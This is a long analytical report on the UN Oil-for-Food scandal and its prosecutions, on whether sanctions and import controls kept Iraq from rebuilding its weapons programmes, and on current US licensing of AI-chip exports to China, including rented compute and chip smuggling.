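The inquiry examined 23 suppliers or groups of suppliers in detail. They had sold Iraq $7.86 billion of goods, and Iraq received more than $500 million in kickbacks on their contracts, about a third of all kickbacks. According to the Independent Inquiry Committee, companies it confronted usually gave one of four answers. Some blamed agents who had acted without permission, and others said they had thought the fees were legitimate. Some denied paying and questioned the evidence, while others admitted it and said that everyone who did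 business with Iraq had to pay.

The first answer could be true of a manufacturer that sold through a local dealer. The second is plausible for transport fees, some of which the UN's own lawyers apparently thought permissible, but much less so for a 10 per cent service fee on a shipment of rice. The third became less convincing over time, because some companies that had denied paying, such as Volvo, later settled with the American authorities.

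Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that some of the documents shown to his government were forgeries. Russia could have supported this claim by opening its state-owned companies' files, but it did not. Galloway denied ever receiving oil or money from Iraq, and no prosecutor charged him. In 2007 the House of Commons suspended him for 18 days after an inquiry into the funding of his anti-sanctions campaign.

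American conservatives thought the inquiry had been too gentle, and National Review Online's *UNder the Law* (2007) mocked Annan for still saying "If there was a scandal". Two of the inquiry's investigators, Robert Parton and Miranda Duncan, had resigned in April 2005. Parton, a former FBI agent who had worked on the Cotecna case, believed that the March report had let Annan off too lightly, and he gave files to a congressional committee. His objection deserves attention because he knew the evidence well, but he and the inquiry's members disagreed mainly about how much to infer from gaps in that evidence.

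The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argued that Iraq had bought the support of influential figures in Russia and France. The inquiry's evidence shows that Iraq intended this and that many such people received oil, but not that the oil changed how either government voted. Russian and French companies sold Iraq billions of dollars of goods, which is a simpler explanation for why their governments wanted looser controls.

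### American cases

New York prosecutors acted first, and by January 2007 they had charged 14 people, including Sevan, according to The New York Sun's *UN Official Indicted*. CBS News reported that they accused Sevan and Nadler of bribery and conspiracy over about $160,000 in oil commissions, slightly more than the inquiry had traced. Annan had agreed to waive Sevan's immunity, according to ReliefWeb (2005). But Sevan had gone home to Cyprus, and his extradition was unlikely, according to JURIST's *Former UN Oil-for-Food chief indicted in US on bribery, fraud charges* (2007). There is no record of a trial.

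Prosecutors had more success with the middlemen. A jury convicted Park in 2006, and he was sentenced to five years in prison. In August 2007 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced that the oil trader David Chalmers, two Bayoil companies and another businessman had admitted their part in the payments to Iraq (*U.S. Announces Four Guilty Pleas in Oil-for-Food Case*, 2007). Chalmers received two years. Oscar Wyatt, an 83-year-old Texas oilman, pleaded guilty nearly four weeks into his trial and agreed to forfeit over $11 million, according to the office's *Texas Oilman Enters Mid-Trial Guilty Plea*. He received a year and a day.

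Companies paid more. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against foreign bribery, prohibits bribes to foreign officials, but a payment to the government itself does not count as one. Prosecutors therefore relied mainly on the act's accounting rules. A company that recorded a kickback as a "service fee" had falsified its books, whoever received the money. At least fifteen companies settled by 2011, including these:

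| Company | Year | Amount paid, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| El Paso | 2007 | 7.7 |
| Chevron | 2007 | 30.0 |
| Volvo | 2008 | 19.6 |
| Fiat | 2008 | 17.8 |
| Novo Nordisk | 2009 | 18.0 |
| AGCO | 2009 | about 20 |
| General Electric | 2010 | 23.4 |

These seven settlements total about $137 million, less than a tenth of the $1.8 billion that Iraq collected on Programme contracts. Siemens paid American authorities $800 million in 2008 and Daimler paid $185 million in 2010, but those settlements covered bribery in many countries, and Iraq was a small part of both.

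### Australia, Britain and France

Australia held the most thorough national inquiry but imposed some of the lightest penalties. In November 2006 a royal commission under Terence Cole, a retired judge, found that AWB had deceived the UN and the Australian government. It recommended that the authorities consider action against twelve people. It cleared ministers of knowing about the payments, a finding critics attributed partly to the commission's narrow terms of reference. The federal police dropped their criminal investigation in 2009. The corporate regulator pursued civil cases, and courts fined AWB's former managing director A$100,000, its finance chief A$40,000 and, in 2017, its former chairman A$50,000. The most serious consequence for AWB, which had paid Iraq more than $200 million, was losing its monopoly on bulk wheat exports in 2008.

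British courts dealt with fewer companies but sent people to prison. Mabey & Johnson, a bridge builder, admitted breaking the Iraq sanctions and bribing officials in Ghana and Jamaica, and agreed in 2009 to pay £6.6 million. Two of its former directors went to prison in 2011. The Scottish engineering group Weir pleaded guilty in December 2010, and the court fined it £3 million and confiscated another £13.9 million.

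The French case against Total and Vitol lasted longest. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Conviction of Total S.A. and Vitol S.A. for bribing foreign public officials* (2023), an investigating judge sent the two companies and 18 people to trial in 2011. In 2013 the trial court acquitted Total and others, including Charles Pasqua, a former interior minister, and ruled that the case against Vitol had come too late. The Paris appeal court convicted both companies in 2016, and France's highest criminal court upheld the convictions in 2018.

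The companies then argued before the European Court that nobody had ever been convicted under the French law on bribing foreign officials, which took effect on 29 September 2000, so they could not have foreseen that it covered surcharges. In October 2023 the judges unanimously disagreed, because both companies knew the oil trade well and had hidden the payments using shell companies and accounts in individuals' names outside Iraq. The concealment was the better argument, since companies rarely hide payments they believe to be lawful.

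The fines were small, however. Total was fined €750,000 and Vitol €300,000, or about $330,000, according to Fin24 (2016). Vitol had already paid $17.5 million in New York in 2007 for similar conduct, more than fifty times as much. The New York case also ended within about two years of the inquiry's final report, whereas the French courts took more than twelve.

### Where little happened

After the final report, Annan asked governments to act against companies under their jurisdiction, according to UN News' *After final Oil-for-Food report, Annan calls for States to act*. The companies linked to kickbacks came from 66 countries, but only a small minority of those countries are known to have prosecuted anyone. No Russian or Chinese company is known to have faced charges at home, although Russian companies had bought nearly a third of the oil and sold Iraq more goods than French companies had.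 Jordan, Syria and Turkey had no reason to punish traders for using agreements that their own governments had signed.

The Volcker inquiry listed India's foreign minister, Natwar Singh, as a beneficiary of oil allocations, and he left the government in December 2005. An Indian inquiry later found that he had helped associates obtain contracts but had made no money himself.

In 2008 Iraq's new government sued dozens of companies in New York, including BNP Paribas, Chevron and Siemens, seeking more than $10 billion to recover its losses. A judge dismissed the case in 2013 and an appeal court upheld the dismissal in 2014, mainly because Iraq's own government had devised the scheme and the law usually prevents a wrongdoer from suing its accomplices. The change of regime did not help because Iraq was still legally the same state, so ordinary Iraqis were left without a remedy.

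### What the UN changed

The inquiry wanted the UN General Assembly to have the main reforms in place by its 2006 session. Annan promised "very active measures" to remove "bad apples" from the procurement department, according to UN News' *Secretary-General vows UN will take energetic steps to prevent future corruption* (2005). But changes to the UN's structure needed the Assembly's support. In 2006 developing countries used their majority in the Assembly to hold back many of Annan's management proposals, which they feared would give more power to the Secretariat and its largest donors.

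| Recommendation | What happened |
|---|---|
| A chief operating officer, whom the General Assembly would appoint on the Council's recommendation | The UN did not create the post, and the Secretary-General still chooses the deputy |
| An independent board in charge of all auditing and investigation | The Assembly created an audit committee, which began work in 2008 but can only give advice |
| Wider financial disclosure and stricter rules on conflicts of interest | The UN extended disclosure to more staff, including procurement officers, and opened an ethics office in 2006 |
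| Common accounting and auditing for programmes that several agencies share | The agencies kept their separate auditors |

In December 2005 the UN also adopted a policy to protect whistleblowers, who had no protection during the Programme. These changes were useful. Wider disclosure, for example, would have forced a procurement officer like Yakovlev to lie on a form to hide the money he took. But the inquiry had wanted auditors whom managers could not ignore, and an advisory committee does not give auditors that power.

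A later scandal exposed the same weakness. In 2022 the head of the UN Office for Project Services, one of the nine agencies that had worked in northern Iraq, resigned over about $60 million that the agency had put into ventures linked to one British businessman. Auditors had raised concerns earlier, but the agency's leaders were slow to respond.

The inquiry's main advice to the Security Council was to set clear aims for any future programme and leave the Secretariat to run it. The Council has had little occasion to follow this advice, because it has not tried to run another country's civilian trade since 2003. Its later sanctions have mostly targeted particular people, companies and goods. The committees that oversee them still decide by consensus, as the 661 Committee did.

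## Did the controls keep Iraq from rebuilding its weapons?

When American and British forces invaded in March 2003, Iraq had no militarily significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear weapons programme. It did have a missile that exceeded the UN's range limit, built with illegally imported engines. The sanctions contributed to Iraq's disarmament, mainly because Saddam Hussein wanted them lifted and did not want to be caught cheating. There is much less evidence that contract review kept Iraq from rebuilding its weapons, since most of the prohibited imports that investigators identified never went through it.

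### How the Iraq Survey Group worked

Charles Duelfer writes in *The Iraq Survey Group and the Search for WMD* that the US Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence set up the group after the invasion. It had more than 1,200 American and British experts, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation. Its first head, David Kay, reported in October 2003 that the group had found a hidden network of laboratories but no weapons. Duelfer, a former deputy chairman of UNSCOM, replaced him in January 2004. The group published its findings in autumn 2004 in the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD*.

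*Regime Strategic Intent*, the report's chapter on Saddam's aims, describes how investigators questioned former ministers in detention, gave some of them written "homework", and compared their answers with captured documents and subordinates' accounts. When they showed Vice-President Taha Yassin Ramadan a document on his role in allocating oil, he gave details of corruption in the Programme. But the detainees expected prosecution, and many blamed people who were dead or had fled. The group could also interview only a few senior officials of the Military Industrialization Commission (MIC), which ran Iraq's arms industry. Its findings on what Iraq had destroyed rest partly on records and site visits, so they are firmer than its findings on what Saddam meant to do next.

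### What Iraq had left

| Field | Before the 1991 war | What ended it | Capacity in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | A few years from a weapon | Bombing, then inspections and Iraq's own decision to stop | Scientists still employed, but much weaker than in 1991 |
| Chemical | Large stocks of mustard and nerve agents | Destruction by Iraq and by UN inspectors from 1991 | Could probably make mustard within six months |
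| Biological | Anthrax and other agents in bombs and missile warheads | Destruction of weapons in 1991 and of the main plant in 1996 | No sign of a weapons programme after 1996 |
| Missiles | Modified Soviet Scuds with a range of 650 km | Destruction by Iraq and by UN inspectors in 1991 | New missiles slightly over the 150 km limit, and designs for up to 1,000 km |

Duelfer confirmed the nuclear, chemical and biological findings to the Senate in October 2004, according to Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*. Iraq's ability to restart its nuclear programme had "progressively decayed" since 1991, according to the report quoted in SourceWatch's *Iraq Survey Group*.

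The evidence is strongest for the Scuds. The investigators found an Iraqi document that listed the fate of all 819 missiles by serial number. Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, the minister in charge of MIC, still suspected that two to four had survived, but only because Saddam's son Qusay had seemed irritated by questions about them. Searches for the missiles found none.

The estimate for mustard gas also came from Huwaysh, who had consulted experts after Saddam asked him about chemical weapons in 1999. Another Iraqi specialist thought production could start within days if Iraq was willing to ruin the equipment. Both estimates cover only making the agent, and Iraq would also have needed munitions to deliver it.

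Duelfer acknowledged a small possibility that some weapons remained, according to the Iraq Inquiry. American troops found about 5,000 chemical munitions between 2004 and 2011, the *New York Times* reported in 2014. Iraq had made them before 1991, and many were corroded. They injured soldiers who handled them, but they were not the arsenal that Washington had described before the war.

### What did Saddam intend?

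The group concluded that Saddam wanted to end the sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his weapons afterwards. He regarded Iran as the main threat and believed that chemical weapons had saved Iraq in the 1980s war with Iran. His presidential secretary said Saddam had told him privately that Iraq would reacquire such weapons. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, thought Iraq would begin with the nuclear programme and could have some capability within two years of sanctions ending. Huwaysh thought many programmes could return within five years.

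However, the investigators found no written plan and no group of officials preparing one. Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading figure in the old nuclear programme, expected Saddam to restart it but had never heard him say so explicitly. He thought the only preparation was keeping the scientists in Iraq. Huwaysh also recalled Saddam saying that Iraq did not intend to resume if the Security Council kept its promise to work for a Middle East without such weapons. Saddam could be fairly sure that this condition would not be met.

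There is good evidence that Saddam Hussein valued these weapons and wanted to keep the expertise to make them. The claim that he would have rebuilt them is plausible, but it depends largely on prisoners' memories and on inference.

### How Iraq paid for and bought prohibited goods

By 1995 Iraq was close to bankruptcy. *Regime Strategic Intent* calls the introduction of the Programme a "key turning point" because it rescued the economy and gave Iraq ways to collect foreign currency. MIC's budget rose from 15.5 billion dinars in 1996 to 700 billion in 2002. The real increase was smaller because the dinar lost value, but MIC also received about $364 million in hard currency in 2002 alone. Its workforce grew by half between 1999 and 2002.

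The Programme was only part of the reason for this recovery. Iraq could not legally spend escrow money on MIC, and most of its illicit income came from selling oil to its neighbours. But the Programme paid for food and medicine that the government might otherwise have had to buy, and for spare parts that kept the oil industry running.

Iraq had learned to evade trade controls in the 1980s. UNMOVIC's *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005) traces the method to the export licences that several governments introduced from 1984, after UN investigators found that chemical weapons had been used in the Iran–Iraq war. The licences caused shortages of ingredients and kept Iraq from buying fermentation equipment for a biological weapons plant, but Iraq still obtained more than 1,000 tons of chemical ingredients through brokers and false papers.

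Suppose an Iraqi missile factory wanted gyroscopes, which help to steer a missile. A typical purchase in the later years might have gone as follows:

1. The factory gave the order to a state trading company that MIC controlled.
2. That company used a private Iraqi firm, which contacted a trading company abroad.
3. The foreign company, or a broker, bought the gyroscopes with an end-user certificate, a declaration of who would use the goods, that named a buyer outside Iraq.
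4. Shippers moved them through one or more countries to one of Iraq's neighbours, and an Iraqi haulier collected them there.

When Iraq bought through intermediaries, the manufacturer might never learn that Iraq was the buyer. Each intermediary took a share, which made the method expensive, and Iraq had to pay with money from outside the escrow account. Its trade protocols with Syria and Turkey provided that money, or provided goods directly. If a neighbour's company delivered goods to settle an oil debt, the UN had no payment to block.

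MIC also hid its dual-use purchases from the National Monitoring Directorate, the Iraqi agency that was supposed to enforce the UN's rules. MIC's managers regarded the directorate as an obstacle.

### The Al Samoud 2 missile

The Security Council had let Iraq keep missiles with a range of up to 150 km, which allowed its engineers to stay in practice. UN inspectors watched their work closely until the inspectors left in December 1998. In 2001 Iraq replaced an unstable design with a wider missile, the Al Samoud 2, which used the engine of the SA-2, an old Soviet anti-aircraft missile. The army received it that December.

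Iraq imported at least 380 of these engines from Poland and possibly Russia or Belarus. According to UNMOVIC, the main missile factory bought them through a private Iraqi firm, a foreign firm and a trading company that MIC controlled. The MIC company also arranged contracts for guidance equipment. These were banned military goods, so Iraq had no reason to submit the contracts to the 661 Committee, and the reviewers in New York, Washington and London had no chance to place them on hold.

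Each Al Samoud 2 needed one engine, and Iraq had made about 76 missiles, which would have left some 300 engines. Iraqi drawings from August 2000 show larger missiles powered by two or five SA-2 engines, with ranges of about 500 and 1,000 km respectively. Three hundred engines would have been enough for 60 of the five-engine missiles. The investigators treated the surplus as a possible sign of such plans, and the drawings support that interpretation. But Iraq had also overbought in the 1980s in case supplies were cut off, and it never built either larger missile.

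In December 2002, a few weeks after inspectors returned, Iraq declared that the Al Samoud 2 had flown beyond 150 km in at least 13 tests, reaching 183 km in the longest. An expert panel ruled in February 2003 that the missile was prohibited, and Iraq began destroying its stock on 1 March under UN supervision. Inspectors saw 72 missiles destroyed before they left Iraq that month. Import controls had not stopped Iraq from obtaining the missile's engines in the preceding years, whereas inspectors who could examine the missile and demand test records got most of the stock destroyed in under four months. An American army on the border also put pressure on Iraq to comply.

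### The aluminium tubes

In 2000 and 2001 Iraq tried to buy about 60,000 tubes of a very strong aluminium alloy, 81 millimetres in diameter. Jordan seized a shipment in 2001 at the United States' request. The CIA believed that Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to enrich it for reactors or bombs. The American government made this claim central to its case for war.

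Centrifuge experts at the US Department of Energy disagreed. The tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick for an efficient centrifuge, but they matched an artillery rocket that Iraq already made. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council in March 2003 that the rocket explanation was more likely.

The Iraq Survey Group reached the same conclusion after the war. It interviewed the people involved and examined the tubes' specifications, which were oddly strict for a cheap rocket. The contents list of its report (Iraq Survey Group 2004) also describes Iraq's attempts to make its own tubes as a possible sign that it did not need such precise ones.

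A dual-use list could identify these tubes by diameter and strength, but not by purpose. Importing them was illegal whatever their purpose, because the Council had also banned materials for conventional weapons, so stopping the shipment was justified even though the CIA was wrong about what they were for. The mistake was treating a suspicious purchase as proof of a nuclear programme when no inspector was in the country to check.

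### Through the contracts or around them?

Nobody has published a complete count of Iraq's prohibited imports. The table below covers the main cases that UN and American investigators described.

| Import | Did the UN review it? | What Iraq did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use goods that Iraq declared, 1996–1998 | Yes | No evidence of use in prohibited programmes |
| At least 380 missile engines, 1999–2002 | No | Built the Al Samoud 2 |
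| Missile guidance parts and test equipment, 1999–2002 | No | Used or intended them for missiles |
| Chemical and biological equipment bought without UN approval, 1999–2002 | No | Used it for permitted purposes |
| Aluminium tubes, 2000–2001 | No | Wanted them for rockets |
| Trucks and other vehicles for military and intelligence bodies | Yes | Diverted them from civilian ministries |

The vehicles are the only well-documented case of military goods reaching Iraq through approved contracts. Everything that went into the prohibited missile came in by other routes. Even the unapproved laboratory and chemical equipment, which included DNA sequencers, seems to have had harmless uses, and Iraq declared most of it in October 2002.

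The Iraq Survey Group's *Suspected WMD-Related Dual-Use Goods and Procurement Transactions* lists another 16 suspicious dealings, excluding one company about which the group later issued a correction. Only five appear to have led to any delivery, including a Turkish firm's sale of injectors of atropine, the nerve-gas antidote. The other eleven were enquiries, offers or unfulfilled contracts. The group did not know whether the UN had approved any of the dealings and did not try to find out, so the list cannot show how well the reviews worked.

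Investigators also had more reason to look for smuggling than to recheck approved contracts. The report's finance chapter discusses how the Ministry of Trade used "cover contracts" to help illicit procurement, and such a contract would have looked innocent to a reviewer. Little is known to have slipped through, perhaps also because the reviews discouraged Iraq from trying. That would be an achievement, but it would have pushed the purchases into the smuggling network, where the UN could not see them.

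### Separating the causes

Bombing in 1991 damaged the nuclear facilities and destroyed the biological weapons plants that the Americans and their allies knew about. It missed the most important biological weapons plant, Al Hakam, which Iraq continued to develop under a cover story.

Import records helped inspectors expose Iraq's biological weapons programme. They found the original packaging of bacterial growth medium, traced the supplier and learned how much Iraq had bought. They used the figures to press Iraq, which admitted on 1 July 1995 that it had produced biological agents in bulk but denied putting them in weapons. It acknowledged an offensive programme only after Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan that August. Iraq destroyed its biological weapons plant at Al Hakam in 1996 under UN supervision. The records were useful because inspectors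 could also visit the sites and question the buyers.

Lack of money only partly explains why Iraq was slow to rebuild its weapons. Saddam kept paying for missile work in 1995, when the economy was at its worst. From 1999 he had much more money, and Iraq repaired machinery for solid-fuel missiles that inspectors had disabled in 1992. The inspectors had left shortly before, so it is impossible to say how much of the revival was due to their absence and how much to the money.

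Import controls mattered most for parts that Iraq could not make. Iraq began deploying another missile, the Al Fat'h, without a guidance system because it could not find or build a suitable one. *Regime Strategic Intent* also says that trade restrictions kept Iraq from producing more Al Samoud 2 missiles. The group's missile chapter argues that strictly enforced sanctions would have led Iraq to make little or no effort to overcome its remaining technical problems. These findings support embargoes on particular parts, but not holds on water pipes.

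After 1998, Iraq's own choices were probably decisive in keeping it from rebuilding its weapons. For almost four years the country had rising income, no UN inspectors and a working smuggling network, yet investigators found no revived nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme. Technical difficulty is a poor explanation for the lack of a mustard gas programme, since Iraq could have made the gas within months. The investigators' explanation is that starting any such programme risked undoing Iraq's progress in weakening the sanctions.

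Some of Saddam's orders fit this. MIC required its staff to sign pledges not to break the rules, in some cases on pain of death. In December 1998, during four days of American and British air strikes, Saddam signed a secret resolution cancelling Iraq's acceptance of every UN demand since the Gulf War. Only three copies existed, and officials who knew of it said nobody acted on it. The group was less sure, because some later missile work was consistent with such an order.

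### Did sanctions work?

George Lopez and David Cortright, two American scholars of sanctions, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2004 that the controls did keep Iraq from rebuilding its weapons. They wrote that sanctions pushed Iraq to accept inspections, blocked materials it needed for weapons, and kept it from rebuilding its army by depriving it of enormous sums in oil revenue. The Iraq Survey Group's final report, published after their article, largely supported their view that Iraq no longer had the weapons.

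The timing is one problem for Lopez and Cortright's argument. Iraq secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons in the summer of 1991, more than five years before the Programme's first goods arrived, when Saddam expected the sanctions to last three years at most. The immediate cause was that the inspections were more thorough than Iraq had expected. They can fairly reply that the inspections and the sanctions were linked, because resolution 687 made Iraq's right to export oil depend on disarmament.

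A more serious objection is that the sanctions were failing. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, Iraq was close to a de facto end to them by late 1999. RFE/RL's *U.S. Report Concludes Iraq Had No WMD When Invaded* (2004) reported that President George W. Bush was still defending the invasion on the day Duelfer testified. Supporters of the war pointed to the finding that sanctions were failing. If Saddam was only waiting for them to end, they had delayed the problem without solving it. But the erosion was reversible. In 2002 the Council agreed on the Goods Review List and brought the inspectors back, although Iraq let them in only under threat of war.

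American policy also weakened what seems to have been Iraq's main incentive to comply, the prospect of ending sanctions. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US Secretary of State, said that Washington did not agree that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq came to associate cooperation with more scrutiny and longer sanctions, and so tried to weaken the sanctions instead.

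Even if the sanctions as a whole restrained Saddam, their harshest parts may have contributed little to that. Lopez and Cortright's argument is strongest for the arms embargo, the inspections and the control of oil money, and much weaker for the long holds on civilian goods, which delayed repairs to Iraq's water supply. The Goods Review List was in force for less than a year before the invasion, too short to show whether its narrower controls could have restrained Iraq with less harm to civilians.

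Nobody observed Iraq after 1991 without sanctions, and the periods available for comparison differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the controls. In the 1980s Iraq had money, foreign suppliers and a war to fight. From 1991 to 1998 it had inspectors and little money, and from 1999 to 2002 it had money, no inspectors and a fear of losing its gains. None of these periods shows what Saddam would have done with sanctions gone and Iran still rearming. Aziz's estimate of two years and Huwaysh's of five were guesses, made in custody, about a decision Saddam never had the chance to make.

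## How are exports of AI chips licensed today, and what would an agreement add?

The United States decides under its own export law who may buy the most powerful AI chips. By May 2026 it had approved sales of nearly 880,000 older chips to companies with Chinese ties, but far fewer seem to have reached mainland China. No international agreement covers this trade. Under the most detailed proposals for an agreement, inspectors would go into data centres and Beijing would have a share in the decisions.

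### Chips and compute

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run large AI models. Compute is the amount of calculation such chips can do. Training a leading model takes thousands of linked chips running for weeks or months. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips.

American rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is twice its peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, times the bit length of the numbers it works on (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Nvidia's H200 can do about 495 trillion of these a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800.

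Governments treat AI chips as dual-use goods because the same chip, such as an H200, can choose advertisements or train a military model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the newest American rule, lists the feared uses, which include better weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and disinformation. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies from one of its controls. But a data centre can switch to another use without moving any chips, so the exemption's reliability depends on how well the exporter knows what the customer is running.

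### Who needs a licence?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, issues export licences for AI chips after consulting other departments. It first restricted these exports on 7 October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since then, a data-centre chip has generally needed a licence if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more, and some weaker chips need one if their performance is high for their area. The H200's TPP is more than three times the main threshold.

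Whether an export needs a licence also depends on the buyer. Before November 2026 the requirement applied to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explained in May that since 17 November 2023 exports to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China have needed a licence, wherever the company is located. The same rule applies to companies from Macau and the other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

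The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have gone further by creating a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

### Selling an H200 to China

Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse any sale of such chips to China. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and the new policy took effect on 15 January. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), BIS reviews sales case by case when a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it reads and writes data, is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X qualifies with a TPP of 20,919, less than half a per cent below the limit. The rule names this chip as an example, so BIS probably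 set the limit with it in mind.

Suppose a Chinese cloud company wants 10,000 H200s. Nvidia must certify several things in its application:

- American customers will not wait longer for their own chips because of the sale, and it will not use up factory capacity that would have served them.
- Total shipments of the H200 to China and Macau will not exceed half of what Nvidia has shipped to customers in the United States.
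- The buyer has secured its premises and will screen its own customers, so that banned parties cannot use the chips over the internet.
- An independent laboratory in the United States will test samples from each shipment before it leaves.

Nvidia must also list who will use the chips remotely from China, Russia and six other countries. The United States charges a 25 per cent tariff on H200s that pass through the country on their way to China, according to the Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

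Two of these four conditions protect American supply and have little to do with the buyer's conduct. The laboratory confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the licence allows, but it cannot tell where they will go afterwards. After delivery, the rule relies mainly on the buyer to police itself. BIS can send officials to visit a buyer, but in China they need the Chinese commerce ministry's cooperation.

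Oddly, the rule also means that BIS will consider an application from Tencent, a Chinese internet company, on its merits if the H200s are for Shenzhen, but will presume denial if Tencent wants the same chips for an office in Singapore.

### Renting instead of buying

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could still rent them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of American AI chips in the early 2020s, partly because data centres there sold compute to Chinese customers. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is one such supplier, according to the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

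The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre anywhere outside the United States that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing the chips among several buildings.

| Chip | TPP | Direct sale to China | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
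|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | Case by case | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | Case by case | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | Presumption of refusal | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | Presumption of refusal | 223 |

"Knows" has a broad meaning here. The exporter must obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including checks on who owns them. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

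The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

Chinese companies can still rent compute inside the United States, because a chip installed there has not been exported. This gap is smaller than it sounds, since American authorities can inspect a data centre in Texas far more easily than one in Malaysia.

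Lawyers also dispute BIS's claim in the rule that its 2023 controls already covered data centres that mainly served Chinese companies. If BIS is right, years of earlier business were illegal. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past deployments contestable. Law firms have an interest in the dispute because they advise the companies at risk, but it is hard to see why BIS needed a new rule if the old one was so clear.

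BIS did not write the November rule by itself. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the term that the Trump administration now uses for AI.)

### How many chips has China received?

The best figures on approvals come from Congress. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing records that companies normally expect to stay confidential. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China. The Associated Press counted 879,868 chips approved across 21 applications by 11 May, about a quarter of the total. The figures for the larger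 approvals below combine data from the Associated Press and the Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026).

| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Chips approved |
|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 |
| ByteDance | about 150,000 |
| Didi | about 100,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |

The committee stressed that some buyers were on the Pentagon's list of companies linked to the Chinese military. Tencent was on the list when BIS approved its purchases. Alibaba, Baidu and BYD were added only in June, after the approvals, according to Eastland and Ford's Bloomberg article *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. However, the Pentagon had briefly named all three in February before withdrawing that version, so BIS had some warning.

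It is also unclear how carefully BIS reviewed the applications. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who say Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Nvidia replied that the process had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions.

An approval is only permission to sell. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reported that about ten companies had clearance by May, but Nvidia had delivered nothing. In July Kessler told the House committee that shipments had begun but were very few. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) also described deliveries as negligible that month, although more buyers had licences.

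Sales then rose, and in the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. In November the company announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped these shipments, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

Nobody has published the number of chips behind the $2.4 billion. At roughly $31,000 each, the 2025 price of the similar H100, the total would be about 77,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved. That is hard to reconcile with a Reuters report, repeated by the Financial Express, that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. Those would be worth almost $19 billion at the same price. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales, or the report was wrong.

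The Hong Kong report does point to an obstacle that American licences cannot remove. Beijing restricts imports of the H200 because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese processors. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so BIS considers any chips waiting there to have already arrived in China.

### Smuggling

Licence records cover only the trade that companies declare. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty to smuggling offences. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s, about 5,000 chips at the price above and enough to train a large model. Prosecutors alleged that members of the network bought chips through front companies, gave false destinations and replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented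 brand.

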